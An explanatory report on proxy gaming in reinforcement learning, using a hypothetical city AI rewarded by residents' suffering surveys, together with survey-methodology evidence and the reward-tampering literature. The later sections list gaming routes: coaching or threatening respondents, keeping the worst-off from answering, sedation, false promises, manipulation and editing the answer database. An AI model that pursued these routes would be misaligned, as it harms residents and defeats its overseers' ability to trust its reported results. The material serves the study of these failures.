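# Proxy gaming in self-training systems: when an AI lowers reported suffering without relieving it

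## What is the survey example, and what does it illustrate?

Proxy gaming is a failure in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system raises its score on a measurement without improving what its designers wanted the measurement to track. Researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming. It can happen whenever designers care about something they cannot observe directly and have to measure something else instead. Suffering is a hard case because we usually find out how much another person suffers by asking them.

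In this thought experiment, a city wants an AI system to reduce suffering among its residents. Each month the system chooses among moving money between clinics, changing appointment times, and sending messages to residents. A survey at the end of the month then asks a large sample of residents how much they are suffering, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (as badly as they can imagine). The system's score is the average answer with the sign reversed, so a lower average gives a better score. Software then adjusts the system to make actions that came before good scores more likely and actions that came before bad scores less likely. This cycle repeats many times, and no doctor or official tells the system which actions were good.

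This kind of training, by trial and score, is called reinforcement learning. It changes the system's policy, the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation, to raise a number called the reward. The designers want to change how much people suffer, which is the target quantity. The survey answers are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that quantity. Each answer is a respondent's report of a state, and it has to be distinguished from the state itself because either can change without the other.

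Training might arrive at either of two policies. A treatment policy spends the budget on pain clinics and on shortening the queue for surgery, so people hurt less and report less pain. A coaching policy spends the same money on messages telling every resident, shortly before survey day, that most of the neighbours answer 3 or 4 and that a high answer brings a home visit from an official. People then report less pain, although they hurt as much as before. In this example, both policies lower the average report from 6 to 4.

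Some arithmetic makes the problem exact. Pretend for the moment that suffering has a true value on the survey's own scale. Write *s* for the respondents' average suffering, *m* for their average report, and *g* = *m* − *s* for the gap between the two. Then

reward = −*m* = −(*s* + *g*).

At the start, the suffering *s* is 6 and the gap *g* is 0. Under the treatment policy, *s* falls to 4 and *g* stays at 0. Under the coaching policy, *s* stays at 6 and *g* falls to −2. The reward is −4 either way because the survey yields only the sum of *s* and *g*, so asking more people the same question will not separate them. Lowering the report by lowering the suffering is relief, while lowering it by lowering the gap, as the coaching policy does, is proxy gaming. The sum does not depend on what the system understands or intends. A real policy might do some of both. For example, a doctor who listens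 carefully may ease a patient's distress and also change how the patient describes it.

People would call the system in the example self-training, a term with two meanings. In the broad sense, the system learns from its own trials. It acts, receives a score from real residents and changes its policy, with no person checking each step. In the strict sense, the system also computes the score. Surveys are slow and expensive, so the city might have the system build a model of how residents answer and use the model's predictions as the reward between surveys, or in place of them. To game a survey that residents fill in, the system has to change what somebody says. If the reward comes from predicted answers, the policy can drift towards situations in which the model wrongly predicts contented replies, without influencing any resident.

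### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, a term from economics named after Charles Goodhart, who was Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the papers from a July 1975 conference on monetary economics in Sydney, identifies one of them, Goodhart's "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", as the first reference to the law. Goodhart wrote more narrowly, with central banks in mind, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". A central bank notices that some measure of money moves in step with the economy, bases policy on that measure, and finds that the two no longer move together. According to an account repeated in McIntyre (2000), this happens because financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset.

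Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities the law concerns can be genuine rather than coincidental. They depend, however, on the institutions in place while the data accumulated. The link between survey answers and suffering is a regularity of this kind. People who say 8 generally are worse off than people who say 3, and a statistician could confirm this from years of old surveys. But in those years nobody gained much by moving the answers, so the surveys are weak evidence about a year in which a system's entire reward depends on the answers.

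The version of the law most people know came two decades later, from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following him in a 1997 article on audit in British universities, wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's but makes a much stronger claim. Read literally, it would make the city's survey worthless on the day it became a reward. Goodhart wrote of a tendency and of pressure, both of which come in degrees. His wording fits the example better, since a proxy can stay useful under light pressure and fail under heavy pressure.

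McIntyre also compares the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, arguing that measuring a system usually disturbs it. The comparison doesn't quite fit the survey. Asking residents how they feel may disturb them a little, but attaching a reward to their answers causes the larger problem.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of government programmes, had reached a similar conclusion, probably earlier, since formulations of his law go back to 1969. His law is closer to the survey example than anything about money supply because it concerns social indicators. According to Campbell's law, the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it was supposed to monitor. His clearest illustration was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors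 were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. They turned out to be teaching the answers to particular test items, which corrupted both the scores and the teaching. The coaching policy similarly corrupts the survey results and harms care, because it spends money on messages that would otherwise go to clinics.

### Earlier versions of the example

In AI, the precursors of the survey example mostly concern happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a plan for making powerful machines safe. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he could imagine a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines values instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces,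 voices and body language. Designers would then build this learned recognition into more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are not. He added that machines could learn to predict future human happiness and use their own predictions as values too, which is self-training in the strict sense.

Hibbard himself warned that a machine that maximised average human happiness might be rewarded for the deaths of unhappy people. The city's survey has the same defect, since its average improves when the residents who suffer most drop out. He proposed modelling the machine's values on a mother's love, which attends to each child separately. That would discourage the machine from sacrificing individuals to improve the average, but it would not help if the machine had found a way to change how each individual looks or sounds.

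Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, targeted that weakness when he asked whether a superintelligence built to Hibbard's plan would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) thought the question absurd. He replied that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will be feasible to build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than any person, and that such a system will not mistake a molecular picture for a smile.

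Yudkowsky answered in a post called *Magical Categories*. He argued that a set of photographs of smiles and frowns fits a vast number of possible concepts, only some of which include the molecular smiley face. Nothing like it appears in the photographs, so they don't determine which concept is right, and the choice depends on how the system generalises. He illustrated this with a story, which he admits may not be true, about a neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks but had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

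He then supposed that Hibbard had a flawless smile recogniser and argued that the plan would still fail. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work correctly. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix a human face in a permanent smile and start making copies. This part of the dispute bears most directly on the survey. Hibbard's reply about accuracy addresses the worry that a machine will misread the proxy, but a machine can read a survey score without difficulty. The coaching policy scores well even when every answer is recorded correctly.

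According to Yudkowsky, Hibbard revised the plan in 2004 so that expressions of human agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. This is very close to surveying people. Yudkowsky objected that the machine could then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" One commenter under the post accepted the general point but found the smiley faces wildly implausible, and suggested a contentment drug in the water supply as a better illustration. The complaint is reasonable, because examples involving galaxies and molecular machinery suggest that only a superintelligence could fail this way, when a system could carry out the coaching policy with just a mailing list.

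In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern "perverse instantiation", meaning that a system satisfies the stated criterion of its goal in a way that violates what its programmers meant. In his example, a hypothetical system told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a grin. Telling it to make people happy replaces the outward sign with an inner state and rules out that solution, but the system can still meet the new goal by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

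In an online forum exchange about what goals a superintelligence should have, one participant pointed out that an AI cannot optimise happiness without data on it. Self-reports could supply that data, but if the AI force-fed everyone the drug MDMA, people would probably report being very happy. The other participant answered that no AI needs to measure happiness, because people can look after their own, and a good friend wishes you well without measuring how happy you are. This view of how machines should treat people has some appeal, but it gives up happiness as a training target, because reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward.

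In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano applies the argument to a whole society rather than a single machine. He writes that one can get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many kinds of persuasion and seeing which work, but trial and error cannot help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano lists several such pairs, including reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and improving someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life. Institutions already tend to pursue the measurable goal in each pair. He argues that machine learning will widen the gap between the two, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for ones that improve a measured score. He expects people to cope for a while by noticing failures, improving the proxies and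 adding restrictions, until the systems become too complex for human reasoning to keep up.

One critic thought this unlikely, arguing that people apply a new method everywhere and quickly notice where it does not solve their problem. The critic's example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve linear optimisation problems, and then used it to plan his diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he settled for a common-sense diet.

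Another reader replied that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he was free to ignore, while a system that learns by reinforcement has to act on the world to learn anything. The failure in the survey example is also harder to notice. Dantzig could see that he shouldn't drink five hundred gallons of vinegar, but when the coaching policy succeeds, the city sees its suffering figure fall from 6 to 4, as it hoped, and would need evidence other than the survey to find out that nobody feels any better.

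## What does a survey of suffering measure, and what happens when it becomes a target?

Several steps lie between a resident's suffering and the number in the city's records, and each can widen or narrow the gap *g* between the two. Take a resident who has suffered at about 6 for most of the month and who answers 4. She has to recall the month, and the last few days may count for more than the rest. She has to turn what she recalls into a number, and her idea of the worst suffering imaginable may differ from her neighbour's. An earlier question may have set her thinking about her health or her debts. She may be talking to an interviewer or filling in a form alone. She may also want to please the person asking, or fear what a high answer will bring. If each influence adds something to the answer or takes something off it, then

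report = suffering + memory + scale use + question order + interview mode + motive,

and the last five terms together make up the gap. Simple addition is too tidy, since an interviewer's presence, for instance, matters partly because it gives people a motive to sound cheerful. But it helps to explain why surveys can be useful despite all these influences. Some of the terms vary from person to person without any pattern, and these roughly cancel in the average of a large sample. Others push everyone's answer the same way every month. They make the level wrong, but they drop out when the city compares one month with the next. The comparison goes wrong when one of these terms changes between the two months, because the change then looks like a change in suffering.

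### Evidence that the answers carry information

A measure is reliable if it gives much the same result when nothing has changed, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers can't directly compare a report of suffering with the suffering itself, so they judge validity indirectly. A question has face validity if it looks like a sensible way to ask about its subject. It has convergent validity if the answers agree with other measures of the same thing, and construct validity if they rise and fall when theory says they should.

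Most of the evidence concerns well-being in general rather than suffering. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines for national statistical offices on how to ask about well-being (OECD, 2025). It reports that life satisfaction, positive feelings and a sense of purpose are strongly correlated with people's later physical and mental health, and with how they do in education and work. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries were asking about life satisfaction in national household surveys. The OECD also reviewed research done since the guidelines' first edition in 2013 and found that much of it supported the methods and the core questions.

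Average life satisfaction in a survey can be steady from year to year. *Survey framing and mode effects in life satisfaction responses* (Wavrock, Schellenberg and Boulet, 2023) pooled answers from more than 470,000 people in 20 surveys by Statistics Canada, the national statistical office. In the agency's health survey, which reached more than 50,000 people a year, the average on a 10-point scale was 8.08 in 2017 and 8.10 in each of the next two years. Answers also varied with circumstances as expected. People who called their health poor rated their lives almost 3 points lower than people who called it excellent, after adjustment for age, income and other differences. Part of that difference may come from the way people answer, because the same person rated both health and life in the same survey, and someone who likes to sound positive will rate both more highly.

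Reported feelings also track events. In *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, the economist Angus Deaton studied about a million answers to a daily poll from 2008 to 2010. Reported worry and stress rose quickly in the second half of 2008 and peaked around the time of the stock market's low in March 2009. People also reported better moods at weekends, but their evaluation of life as a whole hardly changed over the week, as one would expect if questions about mood and life evaluation measure different things. A city that wants to know how its residents are doing should pay attention to answers like these.

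### Changing the answers by changing the interview

The same poll provided one of the clearest cases of answers changing when people's lives had not. In January 2008 the polling company Gallup began phoning 1,000 randomly chosen American adults a day. Interviewers asked them to imagine a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and say which rung they stood on. Because it was an election year, they asked about politics before the ladder question, for example whom people planned to vote for.

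Deaton found movements in the ladder scores that no event could explain. The largest jump was a rise on 6 April 2009. The main events of that day included an earthquake in Italy and the unveiling of the US defence budget, neither of which would lead Americans to rate their lives so much higher. Judging by the usual relation between national income and ladder scores, income per head would have had to more than double to produce a rise that large.

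The questionnaire had caused the odd shifts that Gallup noticed in its results. From 6 January 2009, Gallup split its sample at random, so that half the respondents heard the political questions first and half went straight to the ladder. Over the next three months, the political half placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower. Deaton calculates that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by as much. On 6 April, Gallup followed the political questions with one about whether respondents were satisfied with their personal lives. The difference between the halves fell below 0.1 of a rung, and Gallup kept the new question in the poll.

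Respondents who had heard the political questions were also 1.7 percentage points more likely to say they had felt a lot of stress the day before. The questions could not have changed the previous day's stress, so at least part of their effect was on what people reported rather than on how they felt. They may also have made people feel worse for a moment, in which case the low answers were partly accurate. The uncorrected figures suggested that Americans had more than recovered from the financial crisis by the spring of 2009, but after Deaton's corrections, average well-being was still below its January 2008 level at the end of 2010.

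A survey's overall subject can have a similar effect. In Canada, average life satisfaction appeared to fall by 0.78 points between 2014 and 2015. Statistics Canada had switched that year from a survey about crime to one about how people spend their time, and Wavrock and colleagues attribute about 0.44 points of the fall to the switch. Before rating their lives, people in the time-use survey had answered questions such as whether they felt trapped in a daily routine. People in the crime survey had answered questions about a long list of crimes and abuses, most of which had never happened to them, and may have felt fortunate by comparison.

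Answers also vary with how the survey is conducted. Canadians who completed the survey online rated their lives 0.46 points lower than those who answered by telephone, again after adjusting for differences between the groups. In the 2019 survey on safety, 31% of telephone respondents gave the top rating of 10, compared with 22% of online respondents. Respondents were not randomly assigned to a method, and the online group was richer and better educated, so some unmeasured difference may remain. *Comparability of web and telephone survey modes* (2017), which used data from Luxembourg, also found that web respondents were more likely to report low well-being.

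People's reluctance to tell a stranger that they are unhappy doesn't fully explain the difference. If it did, face-to-face interviews should produce the most cheerful answers, but respondents to the Canadian health survey gave slightly lower ratings in person than by telephone. *Happy talk* (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2016) found the same direction of difference in Britain. The OECD considers the evidence on web surveys unsettled, partly because some studies find only small differences. Still, if the city replaced its online form with telephone calls halfway through the year, a fall in reported suffering would be weak evidence that people were suffering less.

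Much of the OECD's advice is meant to keep such influences small and constant. Well-being questions should come near the start of a survey, and never straight after questions about income, politics or being a victim of crime. Questions about feelings should cover the past 24 hours or less, since people remember longer periods less accurately. The OECD asks for at least 2,000 respondents, and preferably 5,000, and it does not accept answers that one member of a household gives on behalf of another. It also recommends publishing the share of people below a threshold alongside the average. In the city, that share would show whether the worst-off residents had gained anything.

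This is good advice for a statistical office that wants to know the truth, but it gives less protection when somebody gains from a particular answer. The OECD concedes that careful design reduces people's tendency to give socially acceptable answers but doesn't eliminate it.

### Remembering less pain

The city asks its question at the end of the month, so the answers depend on memory. In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water grew slightly warmer but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it involved more discomfort overall.

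The usual explanation is that people judge a painful episode mainly by its worst moment and its last moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors could use this with real patients. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and at the time of the trial it was often painful. The researchers randomly assigned 682 outpatients to the normal procedure or to one with a different ending. Staff opened the sealed envelope containing the assignment only once the tube was fully inserted, so that knowing it could not affect the earlier part. In the modified group, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

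During the colonoscopy, patients moved a marker on a screen to show how much it hurt, and a computer recorded a rating from 0 to 10 every minute. After the drugs had worn off, patients rated the total discomfort on a 10-centimetre line. They also ranked the colonoscopy against other unpleasant experiences, such as a visit to the dentist.

| | Normal procedure | Modified procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
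| Average pain throughout (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Length (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of the listed experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |

The differences in final pain, remembered discomfort and ranking were statistically significant. Those in average pain, worst pain and length were not.

The trial did not show that the modified group suffered more in total, although people often cite it as proof that patients can suffer more and remember less. Leaving the tube in for extra minutes does add some pain for any one patient. But the procedure varies widely in length between patients, and the modified group's average time was less than a minute longer. Multiplying average pain by average length, which is only a rough guide to the total, gives about 99 for the normal procedure and 97 for the modified one.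 The trial did show that a milder ending improved the remembered score by about 10% with no detectable reduction in pain over the whole procedure. The cold-water experiment is better evidence that a person can prefer the episode with more pain, since each volunteer went through both.

In the hospital, remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain during the procedure, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with the length of the procedure was only 0.10. A survey that relies on memory will therefore detect a drop in the intensity of pain but may well miss a drop in its duration. In the city, training a system on such a survey would give it little incentive to shorten the queue for surgery if it could make the days before the survey more pleasant.

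Redelmeier and colleagues had a good reason to change patients' memories. People who remember a colonoscopy as dreadful may skip the next one, and repeat examinations can catch cancer early. Over about five years, 53% of the modified group came back, against 48% of the others. The difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the examination and what doctors had found. Their summary was that "sometimes things seem better even though they are not". A doctor might accept that to get patients back for the next examination, but it would be a failure for a city that wants to reduce suffering.

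### Pain scores and hospital payments

None of these studies attached a reward to the answers, but for several years American hospitals were rewarded based on their patients' answers to a survey. HCAHPS (the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems) is a national survey of recently discharged patients, run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency responsible for public health insurance for older Americans. It used to ask patients how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. The answers ranged from "never" to "always", and hospitals got credit for the share of patients who said "always".

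From October 2012, the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme tied a small part of hospitals' Medicare income to their performance. CMS withheld 1% of certain payments at first, and later 2%, and redistributed the money according to a score. The patient survey initially made up 30% of the score, and pain was one of the survey's eight topics, so roughly a few hundredths of one per cent of the payments depended on the pain answers. But hospitals also published their results and competed on them, and some managers passed the pressure on to individual doctors.

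Doctors worried that the easiest way to get an "always" was to prescribe opioids, at a time when addiction and overdose deaths were rising. The evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores on Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems Survey* (Lee et al., 2017) compared hospitals in Michigan and found no correlation between how much surgeons prescribed after operations and the hospitals' pain scores. *Prescription Opioid Use and Satisfaction With Care Among Adults With Musculoskeletal Conditions* (Sites et al., 2018) found that patients who used more opioids tended to be more satisfied with their care, but it measured general satisfaction rather than the HCAHPS pain answers and could not establish that the drugs were the cause. Neither study settles whether doctors changed their prescribing because of the survey, since they could have done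 so on a mistaken belief about what raises scores.

CMS said in 2016 that it knew of no research linking the pain questions to prescribing, but it removed them from the payment formula to end any pressure doctors might feel. In 2018 it replaced them with questions about whether staff had talked to patients about their pain, and it stopped asking those in October 2019.

Unlike the coaching policy, opioids often do relieve pain, at least for a while, so a patient who answers "always" may be giving an accurate report. The harm comes later, as dependence, which the survey did not cover. A hospital that prescribed too freely would have improved pain relief while damaging something else the survey's designers cared about. The replacement questions avoided this problem by asking about conversations instead of results, but a hospital can talk to patients about their pain without relieving it. Once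 CMS had removed the questions altogether, the national survey could no longer show whether hospitals were treating pain badly.

### Happiness as a goal of government

Economists have debated the same problem at the scale of a country, because some happiness researchers want governments to choose the policies that most raise average reported happiness. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argued against this in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007). People have answered surveys fairly honestly, they argue, partly because little depended on their answers. Once a government promises to maximise a happiness index, it has a reason to influence the figures, as governments have done with unemployment statistics. Citizens also have a reason to distort their answers, since a group that reports being miserable might receive more public money.

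In the city, these two pressures would work in opposite directions. Residents who hope for a new clinic will overstate their suffering, while the system gets a better score when they understate it. The two may not cancel out, because the system can adjust its messages every month and the residents mostly cannot coordinate. Frey and Stutzer would rather use happiness research to inform public debate and the design of political institutions, and let citizens decide what to do with the findings.

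Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* that a single question about happiness or satisfaction leaves out things people care about, even when they answer honestly. When researchers ask people which of two options they would choose and which would give them the higher well-being rating, some choose the one they expect to rate lower. They may be thinking of their family's welfare or of control over their own lives. A government that maximised the rating would override those choices.

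A further difficulty is that people adapt to hardship. Deaton quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter may still score well on happiness after learning to have "realistic" desires. Deaton accepts the argument and concludes that governments should not base policy on a measure that adapts in this way. He adds that how much people adapt is an empirical question. In the data he reviews, emotions adapt more than people's evaluations of their lives do, and poor people generally recognise that their lives are going badly. It is harder to say whether people can be sincerely mistaken about how much they are suffering, and the answer affects what should count as gaming.

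The data are still worth collecting. The OECD presents well-being surveys as a complement to objective measures, and over half of its members use them in national well-being programmes. A finance ministry that sees life satisfaction fall while income rises learns that something has gone wrong and can investigate. The city's system has only the level of reported suffering, and no reason to find out what causes it.

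### A pain treatment that learned from patients' reports

One clinical trial is much closer to the city's system because its software used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on what patients reported. Cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic pain teaches people ways of thinking and acting that help them cope and stay active. A standard course takes ten hour-long sessions, and therapists are scarce. John Piette of the University of Michigan and his co-workers tested whether software could give each patient only as much of a therapist's time as they needed.

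*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) set out the plan before the trial began. Every patient would start with an hour-long telephone call with a therapist. Each week after that, the system would recommend another hour-long call, a 15-minute call with the therapist, or an automated telephone session. The reward was the number of steps the patient had walked. Patients wore a pedometer and reported its count in automated daily calls. In the same calls, they answered questions about their physical functioning and whether they had practised the skills they had learned, and the system used these answers to decide what to recommend. It learned from each patient's progress and from that of similar patients.

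The researchers noted that when patients describe their past symptoms to a therapist, recent experiences and current mood can weigh too heavily, and patients may say what seems socially acceptable. Counting steps every day avoids much of this, but it also moves the reward a little further from the target quantity, since a person can walk more and hurt just as much. However, one aim of this therapy is to get people to do more despite pain.

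Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022) reported the results in a paper with the same main title. Among 278 patients, those whose treatment the system adjusted improved at least about as much in pain-related disability as those who had the standard ten telephone sessions, and they needed less than half the therapist time. According to Healio (2022), a medical news site, twice as many patients in the AI group as in the comparison group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability and pain intensity after six months.

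The short list of actions ruled out most of what the coaching policy does. The system could not write messages, tell patients what others had answered or threaten them with a visit, and experts had prepared the content of every session in advance. The 2016 plan still left some room for gaming, because patients reported their own pedometer counts. If patients tended to round their steps up after an hour with a sympathetic therapist, the software would have credited the hour with walking that never took place and recommended more such hours.

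There is some reason to think this did not produce the results. The researchers also judged the treatment by measures of disability and pain, which were not part of the reward, and patients did well on those too. These measures were also self-reports, so a patient who exaggerated steps to please the researchers might have understated pain for the same reason. But patients in the comparison group also had therapists to please, and spent more time with them, so a wish to please the therapist would more probably have improved that group's scores than the AI group's. The effect of the daily automated calls is harder to rule out, because answering questions about their progress every day may have changed how patients described it six months later.

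## In what ways could a system lower the reported figure, and which are gaming?

The city's system has far more ways to raise its reward without helping anyone than the software in the pain trial had. Sorting them takes two more terms, because the formula used so far, reward = −(*s* + *g*), covers only the people who answer and assumes that nobody alters their answers afterwards. Write *S* for the average suffering of everyone who lived in the city when the programme began, *c* for the respondents' average suffering minus *S*, and *e* for any change to the average after people have answered. Then

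reward = −(*S* + *c* + *g* + *e*).

At the start, *S* is 6 and the other terms are 0. Relief lowers *S*. A policy games the proxy if it raises the reward only by lowering the other terms.

### Routes to a lower figure

The system can lower the reported figure by relieving suffering, as its designers intended. Suppose a resident with a worn hip faces a nine-month wait for surgery. The system moves money to the surgical clinic, she has the operation after two months, and her reported suffering falls from 7 to 3 because she hurts less. Messages can also bring relief, for example by telling someone about a free clinic she didn't know about, so the kind of action alone doesn't show whether the system is gaming.

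The system could also change who answers. Suppose 40 of every 100 residents would answer 9 and the other 60 would answer 4, for an average of 6. If the 40 stop answering, only *c* changes and the average drops to 4, although nobody has lied or feels any better. The system might cause this by booking hospital appointments for the worst-off residents on survey day, or by sending them to clinics outside the city for the month.

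Ordinary surveys raise a similar worry. Skidelsky's *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* discusses a ranking of American states by life satisfaction in which Louisiana came out high despite Hurricane Katrina. Andrew Oswald and Stephen Wu, the economists who compiled it, noted that Louisiana had also scored well before the storm. They still advised caution, because the storm had probably changed who lived there, and the people who remained were not a random sample.

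Changing the question or its timing affects *g*. If the city lets the system send the survey invitations, the system may learn to send them on Saturdays, when people report better moods. If it can edit the questionnaire, it may learn to open with a question that improves people's mood, as Gallup's question about personal life seems to have done. Moving pain treatments to the days just before the survey is a mixed case, since residents do feel better on those days.

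The system could get false answers by flattering, rewarding or threatening residents. It might praise them for being tougher than people in other cities, offer a shopping voucher to anyone who answers 4 or less, or, like the coaching policy, warn of a visit from an official. A resident who lowers her answer because of the voucher or the warning knows she feels worse than she says.

Other messages could lower the answers people sincerely give. Suppose the system tells residents for a year that constant back pain is a normal part of getting older and that they should reserve a 10 for torture. A woman whose back hurts as much as ever now sincerely answers 4 instead of 6. The system could also tell her, falsely, that it has booked her an operation. She would worry less and say so, and this would be a kind of relief until she found out the truth.

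The last two routes need little cooperation from residents. The system could move money from physiotherapy to a clinic that hands out strong sedatives, so that drowsy patients answer 1. If it had access to the city's computers, it could also replace the 6s in the database with 4s, which would lower *e* without changing residents' condition.

### Gaming and tampering

Some of these policies exploit the survey as the city designed it, while others change the survey or the people who fill it in. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) similarly distinguishes reward gaming, in which a system exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward, from reward tampering, in which the system modifies that process. So far, this report has used "proxy gaming" for both.

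Everitt and Hutter illustrate tampering with a simple computer game in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area. Two settings, each either −1 or +1, determine how much a diamond and a rock are worth, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on a particular square. An agent that maximises its reward will set both to +1 and then push both diamonds and rocks into the goal area. Everitt and Hutter call this reward function tampering. In another version, which they call input tampering, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds onto its own camera and collect reward for diamonds that do not exist. In the city, the system would tamper with the reward function by rewriting the software that averages the answers, and with the input by changing the answers stored in the database.

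Actions that influence the respondents are harder to classify. Everitt and Hutter call it feedback tampering when an agent influences the feedback people give it. Their examples include preventing people from giving feedback and manipulating people into giving feedback that raises the reward without benefiting those people. They were writing about feedback used to train a separate reward function, but the idea also applies to a city where the survey answers themselves are the reward. By their usage, the coaching policy and keeping the worst-off residents away from the survey are both feedback tampering.

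In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. They call most of what the chatbots did "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", because the system exploits the way people already give ratings. In an appendix on terminology, they suggest keeping "tampering" for deeper and longer-lasting influence, such as a change in what a person wants or values. They admit that the mathematics allows either description.

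Under this usage, the city can tell feedback gaming from feedback tampering by stopping the messages and seeing whether the answers change. If residents gave low answers because they feared a home visit, their answers should climb back to 6 once the threats end, so the coaching policy is feedback gaming. The woman with back pain, who has learned to keep 10 for torture, will go on answering 4, so the year of messages was feedback tampering. Tampering is the more serious problem for anyone checking the system's work, because an independent interviewer who promises confidentiality may get the truth from a frightened resident but will still hear 4 from the woman.

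The test does not settle every case, since fear and habit can also outlast the messages that caused them. Everitt and Hutter point out a more basic difficulty, which is that a formal description of an agent and its environment is not enough to determine whether the agent has tampered with its reward. That depends on which part of the environment counts as the reward function and on what the designers intended to allow. For example, a city would want the system to change how people think about pain if it hired the system to teach them to live with pain, but not if it hired the system to shorten queues.

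### Sycophancy, deception, manipulation and wireheading

Williams and colleagues treat sycophancy, deception and manipulation as forms of feedback gaming, and each can lower the reported figure. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering people to win their approval. If the city's messaging service takes each resident's side against neighbours and doctors, some residents will report less suffering out of goodwill. Deception means causing a false belief in order to gain by it. Examples include the invented operation and, if it is false, the coaching policy's claim that most neighbours answer 3 or 4.

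Manipulation is harder to define. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, uses a definition of it as influence that is both intentional and covert. Its example is a content recommender trained to keep people engaged, which might do so by exploiting their moods and biases. On this definition, praising residents' toughness to get them to report a lower number is manipulation, while openly threatening a home visit is coercion. The paper connects intention to incentive, since a system that can get better feedback by influencing a person has a reason to do so. It leaves open whether current systems are manipulative.

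One reader objected that "covert" cannot be defined objectively, because almost any message will appeal to somebody's biases. The objection has some force for a recommender with millions of items, but in the city, one can ask whether a message would still work if residents knew why the system had sent it. News of a free clinic would still work, but praise for being tough probably would not if residents knew that the system had tried hundreds of compliments and kept the one followed by the lowest scores.

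Wireheading originally meant wiring an electrode into the brain to stimulate its pleasure centres. *Happiness*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, uses the word more broadly to include drugs and other ways of producing happiness directly without changing the rest of a person's life. Heavy sedation is similar, although it removes feeling rather than adding pleasure. AI researchers also use the word for a system that takes control of its own reward signal, as the city's system does when it edits the database. The two uses should be kept apart here because only the first changes what a resident feels.

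### When the respondent means it

Whether sedation is gaming depends on whether the sedated patient still suffers. The same question arises whenever someone sincerely reports that she isn't suffering after the system has done something to her. For example, she may have learned to expect little, felt better after taking a placebo, or had therapy that changed her beliefs about her pain.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and the main theories have different implications for these people. Hedonists think well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Preference-satisfaction theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists think several things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

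| Who says "I am not suffering" | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedated patient | Better off if the pain has gone, though she also loses pleasures | Better off if she wants to be sedated | In less pain, but with less activity, company and understanding |
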